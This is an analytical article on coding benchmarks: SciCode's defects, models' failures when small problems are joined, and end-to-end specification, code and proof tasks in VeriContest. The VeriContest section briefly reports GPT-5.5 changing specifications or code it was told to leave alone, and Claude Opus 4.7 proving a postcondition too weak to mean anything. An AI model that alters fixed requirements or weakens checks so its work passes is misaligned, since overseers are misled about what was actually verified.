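SciCode's *Leaderboard* gives sub-problem and main-problem scores for 15 models. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 28.5% of sub-problems and 7.7% of main problems. Most later sources publish only one of the two scores.

Princeton's HAL leaderboard, which tests agents, gives main-problem rates. The highest is 9.23%, or six problems. Princeton has paused updates, and the newest models listed date from late 2025. The rates are also unstable. For example, o3 appears at 9.23%, 4.62% and 3.08% with the same reasoning setting. The agent software may explain some of that spread, but o3's highest and lowest scores are only four problems apart.

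Berkeley Lab's *About SciCode* also gives main-problem rates, but its tests include the scientific background. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 26.2%, or 17 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.8% in Berkeley Lab's tests and 3.08% on the Princeton leaderboard. The added background probably explains much of this difference, though the software around the model also differs.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes only sub-problem accuracy, and the research group Epoch AI republishes its figures. According to Hu and colleagues, the best scores in July 2026 were 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's SciCode score can therefore appear as 59% in one place and 26.2% in another. SciCode used to count towards Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability, but the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* doesn't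 list it among the nine tests in version 5.0.1.

The highest score on Mercor's SciCode page is 15.0%, but the page doesn't make clear whether this is for sub-problems or main problems. It mentions 65 tasks but describes the benchmark as scored on 288 sub-problems. The 15.0% is more likely a main-problem rate, because as a sub-problem score it would put the best model listed well below GPT-4o's result from 2024. However, it doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 65, so it could be an average over several runs, or 12 of the full 80 problems.

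### Defects in the benchmark

Hu and colleagues suspected that SciCode had errors because the leading models' scores were so close. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 56%. To check, a specialist worked through the science behind each of the 65 test problems, and a second specialist tried to refute every proposed correction.

They found 263 defects. One was that a problem about focusing a laser beam had no unique answer, so they removed that problem, which left 64 main problems and 287 sub-problems. They judged that 192 of the other 262 defects could cause a correct solution to fail, 8 made a test too lenient, and 62 had no effect on grading. They also judged that 177 required knowledge of physics or mathematics to spot, while 85 were errors in the text or code.

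The most common type, with 77 cases, was a test that enforced a convention the instructions left open. Another 33 cases were errors in reference answers or formulas, and 22 were tests that depended on a particular sequence of random numbers or one exact numerical scheme. Some problems had lost numbers from their text, including one that gave a physical constant as "times 10⁻³⁴" without the leading digits. Tian and colleagues had asked a scientist from another field to check that each problem gave all the necessary constants, so these digits may have dropped out later, when someone converted the problems into the released dataset.

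The Haldane problem had four defects. It involves two energy bands with opposite Chern numbers, but the instructions didn't specify which band to use, so a model that chose the upper band would get −1 where the test expected 1. Another test compared Chern numbers without rounding them to whole numbers, although a calculation on a grid gives only approximate values. The test of the final table required every cell to match, even though equally valid methods can disagree about cells near a boundary. The instructions also didn't specify which setting belonged in the rows and which in the columns.

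Hu and colleagues' classification of defects is not perfect. In a problem about light absorption, the expected answers were so close to zero that a function that always returned 0 passed all the tests. They count this among the defects that cause tests to reject correct solutions, but they describe a test that accepts a wrong one.

### Why a faulty test costs the whole more than the part

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's parts have tests that no correct solution can pass. A perfect model would score 95% on the parts. If the faulty tests are randomly distributed, it would pass only 77% of five-part problems (0.95⁵), because one faulty test fails the whole problem.

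The loss depends on where the faulty tests are. If no problem has more than one, they affect a quarter of the five-part problems, and the perfect model solves 75%. If they are all in the same few problems, the model solves 95%.

According to Hu and colleagues, SciCode had 192 defects that could cause it to reject correct solutions. These affected 54% of the sub-problems and 91% of the main problems, leaving only six main problems without one. A defect didn't always cause a failure, since a model could happen to choose the convention that the test expected. For example, the model Seed 2.1 Pro solved 17 main problems on the original benchmark, so at least 11 of those had such a defect.

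A missing library also lowered the sub-problem score more than the main-problem score. Hu and colleagues graded in two software environments, and the older one lacked a plotting library that one problem's code loads. Every sub-problem of that problem therefore failed there, whatever the model had written. Accepting a pass in either environment gave Gemini 3.5 Flash credit for seven more sub-problems, six of them from that problem, but no more main problems.

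### Scores before and after correction

Hu and colleagues tested twelve models on the original and corrected versions of the same 64 problems, with scientific background provided. Most of the scores come from a single run. The main-problem counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Sub-problems, original | Sub-problems, corrected | Main problems of 64, original | Main problems of 64, corrected |
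|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 15 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 13 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 11 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6% | 92.0% | 12 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 15 | 52 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 17 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 92.3% | 16 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 90.2% | 11 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.9% | 91.3% | 15 | 49 |
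| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 14 | 49 |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 10 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 6 | 44 |

Every model scored higher on the corrected benchmark than on the original, by 29 to 40 percentage points on sub-problems and 53 to 70 on main problems. The sub-problem and main-problem rankings of the models are also more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83, up from 0.55. On the original benchmark, Kimi K3 had the highest sub-problem score but came sixth on main problems, while Seed 2.1 Pro came eighth on sub-problems and first on main problems.

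The corrections changed both the tests and the instructions. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues used the corrected tests to regrade the answers models had written for the original benchmark. The number of sub-problems GPT-5.5 passed rose from 160 to 200, and the number of main problems rose from 13 to 25. For DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, sub-problems rose from 130 to 160, but main problems more than tripled, from 6 to 19.

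For the four models with comparable runs, better grading of the old answers accounted for 20% to 35% of the total gain in sub-problem scores. The rest came from clearer instructions and chance variation between attempts, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Clearer instructions might also make the problems easier. Hu and colleagues argue that they added only what a well-posed problem needs, and that seems right in many cases, such as the choice of band in the Haldane problem. But some of the omissions they list are formulas, including the one for saturation power in a problem about fibre lasers. A scientist might be expected to know or derive such a formula, so supplying it could remove some of the difficulty. Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves, and no outside group has checked the corrections blind.

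It is also not entirely clear whether the part scores in the table were measured with gold versions of earlier functions or with the model's own. Hu and colleagues write that each part may call the gold versions, but also that a faulty early part affects every later one. They probably used the model's own code, because they trace some failures in later parts to errors in earlier ones.

### Where the failures fall

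On the corrected benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash has a higher sub-problem score than GPT-5.5 (97.2% against 95.1%) but a lower main-problem score (87.5% against 90.6%). Hu and colleagues report that Gemini failed 8 sub-problems, each in a different main problem, so it lost 8 main problems. GPT-5.5 failed 14 sub-problems, but they were in only 6 main problems. The difference of two main problems could be chance, but it shows why we can't tell from average sub-problem scores which model will complete more tasks.

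Calculated from the same counts, the product baseline is close to Gemini's score but below GPT-5.5's. Its exact value depends on how many parts each problem has. With an average of 4.5 parts per problem and a maximum of 15, the baseline must be between 80% and 83% for GPT-5.5, which solved 90.6%, and between 88% and 89% for Gemini, which solved 87.5%.

On the corrected benchmark, models still score much lower on main problems than on sub-problems when they don't get the scientific background. Without the background, GPT-5.5's sub-problem score falls from 95.1% to 82.6%, and its main-problem score from 90.6% to 65.6%. To find out why, Hu and colleagues examined 31 sub-problems that at least two of three leading models solved only with background. In a problem about an array of trapped nanoparticles, the three models derived three different equations for the same system. In another, the instructions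 gave a non-standard version of a numerical method, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version.

Without background, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash solve almost the same share of sub-problems (82.6%, 81.9% and 80.5%), but their shares of main problems differ more (65.6%, 57.8% and 51.6%). GPT-5.5 solves only six more sub-problems than Gemini, but nine more main problems.

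## Do models that solve code problems alone solve them when joined?

Models that solve code problems alone often fail when the problems are joined. In Fang and colleagues' CodeWalk, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed all 200 bugs it was given one at a time, but completed only 79% of the tasks that combined three bugs. This is better evidence that joining causes difficulty than the gap between part and whole scores on SciCode, where the last part of a problem is also the whole problem. In other CodeWalk settings, however, models did much better on joined problems than their scores on single problems would suggest, mainly because the grader checked a single final answer.

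### How CodeWalk joins small problems

CodeWalk treats each small problem as a node in a graph, with edges between problems that can interact. To make a three-part task, it picks one problem, a neighbour of that problem, and then a neighbour of either. It discards any task that has a part already solved or whose joint reference solution fails. In bug repair, 74% of single-bug candidates passed these checks, but only 25% of pairs and 11% of triples did.

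Fang and colleagues used this method in four settings:

- Bug repair joins bugs whose human fixes change the same file. The agent gets an old version of the project that contains all the bugs, along with a list of failing tests. It doesn't get any bug reports or learn how many bugs there are.
- Proof completion joins functions in the programming language Rust, so that one function's output is the next one's input. The model must write the missing contracts, which state what each function guarantees, and enough of the proof for a checking program called Verus to accept the whole.
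- Complexity analysis joins Python functions in the same way. The model picks one of seven labels, from constant to exponential, for how the running time of the whole program grows with its input.
- Clone equivalence joins pairs of Java methods into two long programs, and the model decides whether the two programs always give the same results. In half of the tasks every pair matches, and in the other half exactly one pair differs.

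In the first two settings the model gets feedback and can revise its work. In the last two it answers once, without running any code.

### Joined scores against the product baseline

The table gives the success rate for each number of parts. The figures in brackets are the product baseline, calculated from the one-part score.

| Setting and model | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
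| Bug repair: GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 86.5% (100%) | 78.6% (100%) | – |
| Bug repair: Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% (67%) | 43.5% (55%) | – |
| Bug repair: Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% (19%) | 6.5% (8%) | – |
| Proof completion: GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% (88%) | 35.0% (83%) | 0% (54%) |
| Proof completion: Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% (77%) | 57.9% (68%) | 0% (28%) |
| Proof completion: Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 0% (1%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
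| Complexity analysis: GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 65.0% (47%) | 57.5% (33%) | 35.0% (2%) |
| Complexity analysis: Kimi K3 | 63.8% | 60.0% (41%) | 48.8% (26%) | 38.8% (1%) |
| Complexity analysis: Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 3.8% (29%) | 1.3% (16%) | 1.3% (0%) |
| Clone equivalence: GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 90.2% (98%) | 89.3% (96%) | 72.3% (89%) |
| Clone equivalence: Kimi K3 | 95.3% | 87.8% (91%) | 90.5% (87%) | 73.3% (62%) |
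| Clone equivalence: Qwen3.5-9B | 79.1% | 57.3% (63%) | 50.0% (49%) | 10.8% (10%) |

Fang and colleagues claim that the scores of frontier models fall by more than independent failures would predict, but their table only partly supports this. Of the 22 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on joined tasks, 14 are below that predicted baseline and 8 are above it. All ten scores in bug repair and proof completion are below it, all six in complexity analysis are above it, and those in clone equivalence are mixed.

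The strongest evidence for the claim comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded in all 200 attempts on single bugs, so its true success rate on them is probably at least 98%. That puts the baseline for three bugs at 94% or higher, well above the observed 79%. Its shortfall in three-part proofs is even larger. Kimi K3's shortfalls at two and three parts are smaller, and each could be due to chance.

In proof completion, the isolated scores also fail to predict which model does better on joined problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than Kimi K3 on single functions (94% to 88%) but lower on chains of three (35% to 58%).

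### Counting composition failures

A model might fail a joined task because it contains a harder bug than the ones in the single-bug tests. To rule this out, Fang and colleagues looked at joined repair tasks where they had also tested every bug alone. Composition failures, in which the model had fixed each bug alone but failed the joined task, made up 8% of Qwen3.5-9B's failures, 39% of Kimi K3's and 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. They conclude that the main obstacle for strong models is the combination of bugs rather than the individual bugs.

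The share of joined-task failures that are composition failures rises with model strength partly by definition. As a model's score on isolated problems approaches 100%, the other kinds of failure disappear. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug it saw alone, so any joined task it failed had to be a composition failure.

The rate of composition failures across all joined tasks is more informative than their share of failures. If the tasks in this analysis were typical, that rate was about 7% for Qwen3.5-9B, 18% for Kimi K3 and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Kimi K3 had fewer opportunities for such failures than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they can only happen when a model fixes each of the task's bugs separately. By the product baseline, Kimi K3 could do this for about 62% of its joined tasks, so it failed roughly 30% of the tasks whose parts it could do, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this rough estimate,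 GPT-5.6 Sol is better at joining, although composition failures make up a larger share of its failures.

Luck can also produce apparent composition failures. A model that fixes a bug 82% of the time may fix it alone but miss it when the bugs are joined, for reasons unrelated to the other bugs. If every outcome were due to luck, the share of composition failures would equal the product baseline, which is 55% to 67% for Kimi K3 and 8% to 19% for Qwen3.5-9B. The observed shares, 39% and 8%, are no higher than that, so they are not evidence that joining makes bugs harder for these two models. Luck explains much less of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, because that model almost never fails on a single bug.

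### When one answer stands for all the parts

In complexity analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35% on ten-part tasks, against a baseline of 2%. The baseline is the chance of labelling all ten functions correctly when they are separate, but the task requires only one label. A random guess among seven labels would be right 14% of the time.

Many mistakes also don't change the final label. If one step takes quadratic time, the answer stays the same even if the model mistakes another step's constant time for linear time. Two mistakes can cancel out, for example if the model underestimates how long a list becomes but overestimates the work done on each item.

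The choice of tasks may also help. Fang and colleagues discard chains whose answer is the label of the slowest part, because a model could get those right without following the chain. Only 3.6% of candidate ten-part chains pass this filter. If most of the remaining chains have the same few labels, guessing a common one would be correct more than 14% of the time.

Clone equivalence has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The results are easier to interpret if tasks where the programs differ are separated from those where they match. When one pair differs, the model needs to notice only that one difference, however long the programs are. On these tasks, with ten parts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% and Kimi K3 scored 94%. A model can also answer correctly without finding the real difference, if it mistakes a harmless difference for a real one.

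When every pair matches, the model has to accept all of them, so the product baseline is a fair comparison. Both models scored 97.7% on single matching pairs, which implies 79% for ten pairs, but they scored 46% and 51%. Kimi K3's overall score of 73% is above its baseline of 62% only because it did well on the other half of the tasks.

This shortfall is less certain than it looks, because 97.7% is 42 correct answers out of 43. With two more mistakes, the baseline for ten pairs would have been 49%, about the same as the observed scores.

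### Why joined tasks fail

One possible cause is that it is hard to locate several bugs at once. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this difficulty separately from that of fixing the bugs. In its benchmark, an agent must find and fix all the bugs in a project without any bug reports. The paper also tested agents with different amounts of help on 20 projects with 684 known bugs. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed by GPT-5.6 Sol and by GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model.

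| Help given | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Locations of the bugs | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Locations, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Bug reports and locations | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Bug reports and locations, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

The last two rows compare joined and separate work when the agent already knows what is wrong and where. The two models score almost the same in separate runs, at 87% and 83%. When they have to fix all of a project's bugs in one run (34 on average), Sol's score drops by 9 percentage points and Luna's by 39, so the separate scores alone would lead readers to badly overestimate Luna.

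Scoring may account for some of this drop. A fix counts only if the project's original tests still pass, so the agent can lose credit for every bug in the project if it makes one careless edit in a joined run, but for only one bug if each is handled in a separate run.

Another cause is that edits interfere with each other. In CodeWalk's repair tasks, every bug shares a file with at least one other, so a fix for one can affect the code around another. Lieret and colleagues observed agents undoing 28 of their own repairs, which passed their tests partway through a run but failed at the end.

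Collisions are much more common when separate agents write the parts. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of requirements that call for different changes to the same code. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requirements in 62% of cases when one agent received both, but in only 16% when two agents each received one and didn't know about the other. In 58% of failures across the tests with agents working in parallel, each agent's code passed its own tests but no merged version passed both sets.

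These figures don't show how often collisions happen in ordinary work, because Mediratta and colleagues kept only pairs whose reference solutions could not simply be merged. They do suggest that knowing about both requirements matters a great deal. When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, the success rate was 54%, close to that of a single agent. Letting agents send each other messages helps less. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents could talk while adding overlapping features, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded only 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both jobs.

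Parts can also fail to fit together when they change different lines. Mediratta and colleagues tested this on a second group of tasks, where two pieces of code had to share an interface. One agent succeeded in 86% of these tasks and two separate agents in 57%. In 53% of the failures in this group, the code merged cleanly but the two pieces didn't match in a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data. Mixing up metres and kilometres in the courier program is the same kind of error.

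In proof completion, each function's contract must guarantee what the rest of the program needs. One CodeWalk task joins a function that takes the last character of each string to a function that looks for the letter z. If the model writes a contract for the first function that guarantees only the length of its output, Verus can prove that the function meets the contract. But it will reject the whole program, because the rest can rely only on what the contract guarantees.

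Even proofs written by people often fail when joined. With the original annotations in place, Verus accepted 86% of the single functions that Fang and colleagues tried, 57% of the two-function chains and 30% of the three-function chains. So proofs that are correct separately don't always form a correct whole. This doesn't make the benchmark unfair, because it includes only chains that Verus accepted.

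Poor contracts are only one of the problems. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed proofs of three-function chains, 70% had errors both in the code that connects the functions and elsewhere in the program. Verus accepted 19 of the model's answers for ten-function chains, but all 19 left out required specifications and so proved something simpler than the task.

Finally, a model may run out of budget. Qwen3.5-9B's score in complexity analysis falls from 53.8% to 3.8% when a second function is added, and Fang and colleagues report that nearly all of these failures were timeouts. Running out of budget probably also explains its 10.8% score in clone equivalence at ten parts. A run that ends without an answer counts as wrong, and a model that always answered could hardly do so much worse than a coin flip.

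Fixed budgets may also affect larger models. In bug repair, the limits are 100 turns, 25 minutes and $1.50, whether the task has one bug or three. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed proofs at two and three functions used the full ten rounds of repair. Some of CodeWalk's decline might therefore disappear if the budget grew with the task. In SWE-sweep's main tests, by contrast, the budget was large enough, since the longest run used only 648 of its 1,000 permitted steps.

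### Bugs fixed one after another

CodeWalk presents all the bugs at once. In ChainSWE, the agent fixes bugs one at a time, and its earlier patches stay in the code. Jin and colleagues tested 100 chains, 97 of which have three bugs.

The later bugs are not harder in themselves. When the earlier fixes came from human programmers, GPT-5.5 solved 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs. When it had to build on its own patches, it solved 63%, 41% and 28%. The first-bug scores are almost the same because there is no earlier patch to build on.

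When GPT-5.5 built on its own patches, most of the drop in its success came after an earlier failure. It solved the third bug in 28% of chains and all the bugs in about 23%, so only about 5% of chains had a correct third fix after an earlier failure. Since it failed the second bug in about 59% of chains, its success rate on the third bug was at most about 9% after a failure, compared with at least 56% when both earlier fixes were correct. Some of this difference may arise because easy bugs occur together, but that probably doesn't explain all of it, since GPT-5.5 solved 76% of the third bugs when it had the human fixes.

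As a result, multiplying GPT-5.5's three carried-over scores gives 7%, about a third of the observed rate. Multiplying its gold-prefix scores gives 33%, which is too high, since GPT-5.5 completed only 24% of chains when it had the human fixes.

The way Jin and colleagues chose the chains probably explains the second error. They kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could solve more than half of its bugs when given the human fixes. This removed chains in which most bugs were hard but kept chains with a single hard bug, which is enough to fail the whole chain. Randomly chosen chains might give a different result.

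To find out how many later failures were due to earlier patches, Jin and colleagues counted the bugs that an agent solved when the earlier fixes were human-written but failed to solve when they were its own. These made up 318 of 663 later failures, or 48%. The true share could be lower, because an agent may pass one attempt and fail the next by chance.

When Jin and colleagues could trace such a failure to one shared file, the earlier patch had usually changed too little, which was about nine times as common as changing too much. In one chain from the MONAI project, the human fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report, and a later test depended on the other changes. An agent can therefore do everything the report asks and still fail later. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests have requirements that nobody could infer from the earlier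 reports.

Keeping their conversation history from one bug to the next made little difference to agents, which scored an average of 36.9% per bug with it and 36.5% without it. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tested agents on chains of software package upgrades and found that they struggled to carry their own changes forward, with an average score of 44.8%.

### Earlier tests with short functions

Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) found composition failures in much simpler code. Their paper, *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, introduced EvoEval, which creates new problems from those in HumanEval. GPT-4 wrote each problem in one set by combining the ideas of two original problems. GPT-4 had solved both originals in 93 of 100 cases, but it solved only 50 of those 93 combined problems (54%).

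A combined problem of this kind may contain new difficulties. Xia and colleagues therefore also made 1,074 simpler chains, in which the second function takes the output of the first as its input. GPT-4 solved 75% of the chains whose two parts it had solved separately, and the other seven models solved between 45% and 62% of theirs.

GPT-4 Turbo still solved 61 of the 195 chains in which it had failed exactly one of the two original problems. The new wording may have helped, or the first function may have produced only inputs that a faulty second function could handle.

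Xia and colleagues also did the reverse, splitting each of 50 HumanEval problems into two parts. GPT-4 solved 47 of the original problems, but for 10 of those it failed one of the parts. They suggest that the models had probably memorized solutions to the original problems, which were public, while the parts were new. Memorization can therefore inflate the score on either the parts or the wholes, whichever were public first. Some models also showed the opposite pattern. Claude 3 failed 11 of the original problems but solved both parts of 6 of them, which suggests that it had trouble planning or combining the steps.

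*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can use their own code. Each task pairs a familiar problem with a harder one, and the model must solve the first and call that solution in the second. GPT-4o scored 90.2% on HumanEval and 75.0% on HumanEval Pro. It scored 86.8% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and 70.9% on MBPP Pro.

These drops reflect added difficulty as well as joining, because the second problem is deliberately harder than the first. Unfamiliarity with the format also seems to lower scores. One worked example raised the score of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, from 76.2% to 84.8% on HumanEval Pro and from 68.3% to 81.2% on MBPP Pro.

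The models in that test date from 2024, but *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) reports a similar gap for newer ones. In this benchmark, a model has to write a class, a group of functions that share data. Qwen3-480B-A35B got 84.2% of the individual functions right but only 45.6% of the complete classes. *ClassEval-Pro* attributes the gap to poor coordination between functions. However, independent failures alone would produce a gap this large in classes with four or five functions.

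### Training on single and joined problems

Fang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B to test whether a model that gets better at the parts also gets better at the whole. The model attempted each training task eight times, and they trained it on at most one successful attempt per task. They did this first with single problems, then added pairs, and then added triples. The table gives success rates on problems held out from training.

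| Training | Bug repair: 1 bug | 2 bugs | 3 bugs | Clone equivalence: 1 pair | 2 pairs | 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 76.6% | 68.0% | 38.9% |
| Single problems | 63.4% | 42.7% | 8.7% | 93.1% | 86.9% | 53.8% |
| Single problems and pairs | 65.0% | 46.3% | 11.5% | 96.2% | 88.9% | 54.6% |
| Single problems, pairs and triples | 66.9% | 52.4% | 12.5% | 96.4% | 89.5% | 56.3% |

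Training on single bugs more than doubled the success rate on two bugs, from 18.3% to 42.7%, but barely raised it on three, from 7.4% to 8.7%. The product baseline roughly predicts the gain on two bugs, rising from 20% to 40%, but it predicts a much larger gain on three, from 9% to 25%.

Adding joined tasks to the training raised the success rate by another 9.7 percentage points on tasks with two bugs and 3.8 points on tasks with three. For clone equivalence, training on single pairs produced most of the improvement at every length.

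The joined tasks may not have caused the later gains. Each stage continued from the model produced by the previous one, so the models trained on joined tasks had more training overall. A fair test would compare them with a model given the same number of extra training rounds on single problems only. The bug-repair results also come from a validation set of just 53 tasks.

Yu and colleagues also found that a model can improve on the parts without improving on the whole task. They compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, tuning raised the HumanEval score by 26.8 percentage points but the HumanEval Pro score by only 8.5. For the 1.5B version, the smallest they tested, the HumanEval score rose from 43.9% to 70.7% while the HumanEval Pro score fell from 37.2% to 33.5%. The tuning data may have resembled HumanEval's short,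 self-contained problems, in which case part of the improvement was specific to that kind of problem.

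## What happens when specification, code and proof must all be correct?

A model succeeds far less often when it must write a correct specification, program and proof than when it writes the program alone. In Xie and colleagues' VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of problems but completed all three stages for only 6.76%. Multiplying its scores on the separate stages gives 7.7%, so the product baseline comes close here. The match seems to come partly from effects that cancel each other out, as with APIFlow-Bench's two-step chains.

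### A correct program with a useless specification

A specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs a program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. A proof shows that the code meets the postcondition for every allowed input, including untested ones. A verifier such as Verus checks the proof.

Suppose the courier firm wants a function, `cheaper`, that takes two quotes, a and b, and returns the lower one. The code returns a if a is less than b, and otherwise returns b. If the precondition is that neither quote is negative, a verifier would accept a proof of any of these postconditions:

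- The result is not negative.
- The result is no higher than a and no higher than b.
- The result is no higher than a and no higher than b, and it equals one of them.

Only the last specification is useful. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy the other two, and the firm would charge nothing for delivery. The verifier can't catch this, because it checks only whether the code meets the specification.

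Claude Opus 4.7 made the same kind of mistake on a VeriContest problem that asked for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Its code was correct and passed every test, and Verus accepted its proof, but its postcondition required only that the result contain two entries. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the same problem, which gave it more to prove, and Verus rejected its proof.

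Specifications are also hard for people to get right. While building the benchmark, Xie and colleagues had to correct 132 of its 1,006 reference specifications. An early specification for the same search problem accepted −9 and −8 as positions in the list.

### VeriContest's separate and end-to-end tests

Xie and colleagues gave ten models one attempt at each stage of each problem, and one attempt at the whole:

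- For the specification, the model gets a description of the problem in ordinary language. Its precondition must be equivalent to the reference one, and its postcondition must accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs to reject.
- For the code, the model gets the same description. The code must pass every test within one second per test.
- For the proof, which has a gold-prefix score, the model must add a proof that Verus accepts to the reference specification and code, without changing either of them.
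- In the end-to-end test, the model gets only the description and writes everything. The specification and code must pass the checks above, and Verus must accept the proof that they match.

The table also gives the product of the three separate scores.

| Model | Specification | Code | Proof | Product baseline | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.16% | 97.51% | 13.82% | 7.70% | 6.76% |
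| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.56% | 94.14% | 12.92% | 2.74% | 3.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.24% | 95.43% | 12.52% | 3.25% | 3.58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.30% | 93.84% | 13.52% | 2.19% | 3.48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7.85% | 83.90% | 6.36% | 0.42% | 1.49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.66% | 53.08% | 6.16% | 0.74% | 1.29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.13% | 92.05% | 5.47% | 0.61% | 1.29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.74% | 82.21% | 6.36% | 0.51% | 1.19% |
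| GLM-4.7-Flash | 3.68% | 43.34% | 5.27% | 0.08% | 0.70% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.40% | 82.50% | 4.57% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

The baseline falls within the 95% confidence interval of the end-to-end score for GPT-5.5 (5.3% to 8.3%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (2.5% to 4.8%). The other eight models all scored above their baselines, some several times higher. GPT-5.4 mini completed 15 problems, compared with the 4 expected from its baseline, and GLM-4.7-Flash completed 7, compared with 1.

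### Why the product comes close

Problems differ in difficulty, which probably explains much of the weaker models' surplus. GPT-5.4 mini wrote only 79 correct specifications when tested on specification alone. If it wrote about as many in the end-to-end test, it also got the code and proof right for 19% of those problems, compared with the 5% expected from its separate code and proof scores. The few problems that a weak model can specify are probably also the easiest to solve and prove.

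GPT-5.5 finished slightly below its baseline, even though unequal difficulty should help it too. Xie and colleagues give its scores for six groups of problems, sorted by source and difficulty. Multiplying the stage scores within each group predicts 79 completed problems in total, but GPT-5.5 completed 68. The whole shortfall is in the easiest group from the contest site Codeforces, where it completed 14 problems instead of the predicted 24. In the other five groups combined, the predicted and actual totals are both 54. Chance may explain some of the difference.

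The match between baseline and result also depends on what the model received at each stage. The code score used in the baseline may be too high, because the model wrote that code without a specification. When GPT-5.5 received the reference specification as well as the description, its code score fell from 97.5% to 84.5%. A common error in this setting was to copy number types that exist only in specifications into the executable code, and a model that writes both together could easily do the same. With the lower code score, GPT-5.5's baseline is 6.7%, almost exactly what it achieved. For Claude Opus 4.7, using the code score from this setting lowers the baseline to 2.7% and makes the match worse.

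The proof score, on the other hand, may be too low. In 36% of GPT-5.5's failed proofs, the model had changed the specification or code it was supposed to leave alone. This kind of failure can't happen in the end-to-end task, where the model writes the specification, code and proof itself. Leaving out those 310 or so attempts would raise GPT-5.5's proof score to 20% and its baseline to 11%. Both figures are probably too high, since the model may have made changes mostly where the proof was hard.

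Depending on these choices, the baseline for GPT-5.5 ranges from about 7% to 11%, and the close match at 7.7% is partly luck. Measuring the proof score on correct specifications does make the product more meaningful. If Xie and colleagues had counted proofs of the models' own specifications, useless specifications like Claude Opus 4.7's would have inflated the score.

### The weakest stage as a ceiling

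VeriContest's stage scores come from separate runs, so a model's end-to-end score could be higher than its lowest stage score, but for all ten models it was lower. Perfect code would raise GPT-5.5's baseline only from 7.7% to 7.9%, while doubling its proof score would raise it to 15.4%.

A near-perfect code score is therefore a poor predictor of how many problems a model will complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote correct code for 92% of problems and Gemini 3 Flash for 53%, but each completed 13 problems end to end. Gemini 3 Flash made up for its weaker code with better specifications and slightly better proofs. Ranking the ten models by code score still gives roughly the same order as ranking them by problems completed (rank correlation 0.87), probably because models that are better at code tend to be better at the other stages too.

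The weakest stage can also change with the test conditions. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 used Verus's error messages to repair its proofs, and its proof score rose from 14.5% after one round to 48.5% after ten. Combining the 48.5% with its single-attempt scores on the other stages gives an end-to-end rate of about 27%, and writing specifications would then be nearly as large an obstacle as proving. This is a projection, because Xie and colleagues tested repair only on the proof stage.

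### VERINA and newer results on it

An earlier benchmark, *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar result. It tested models on 189 small tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72.6% on code, 52.3% on specifications and 4.9% on proofs. The product of these three rates is 1.9%, and o3's end-to-end score was 3.2%, a difference of only two or three tasks. For code and specification together, the product is 38.0% and the observed rate was 41.2%.

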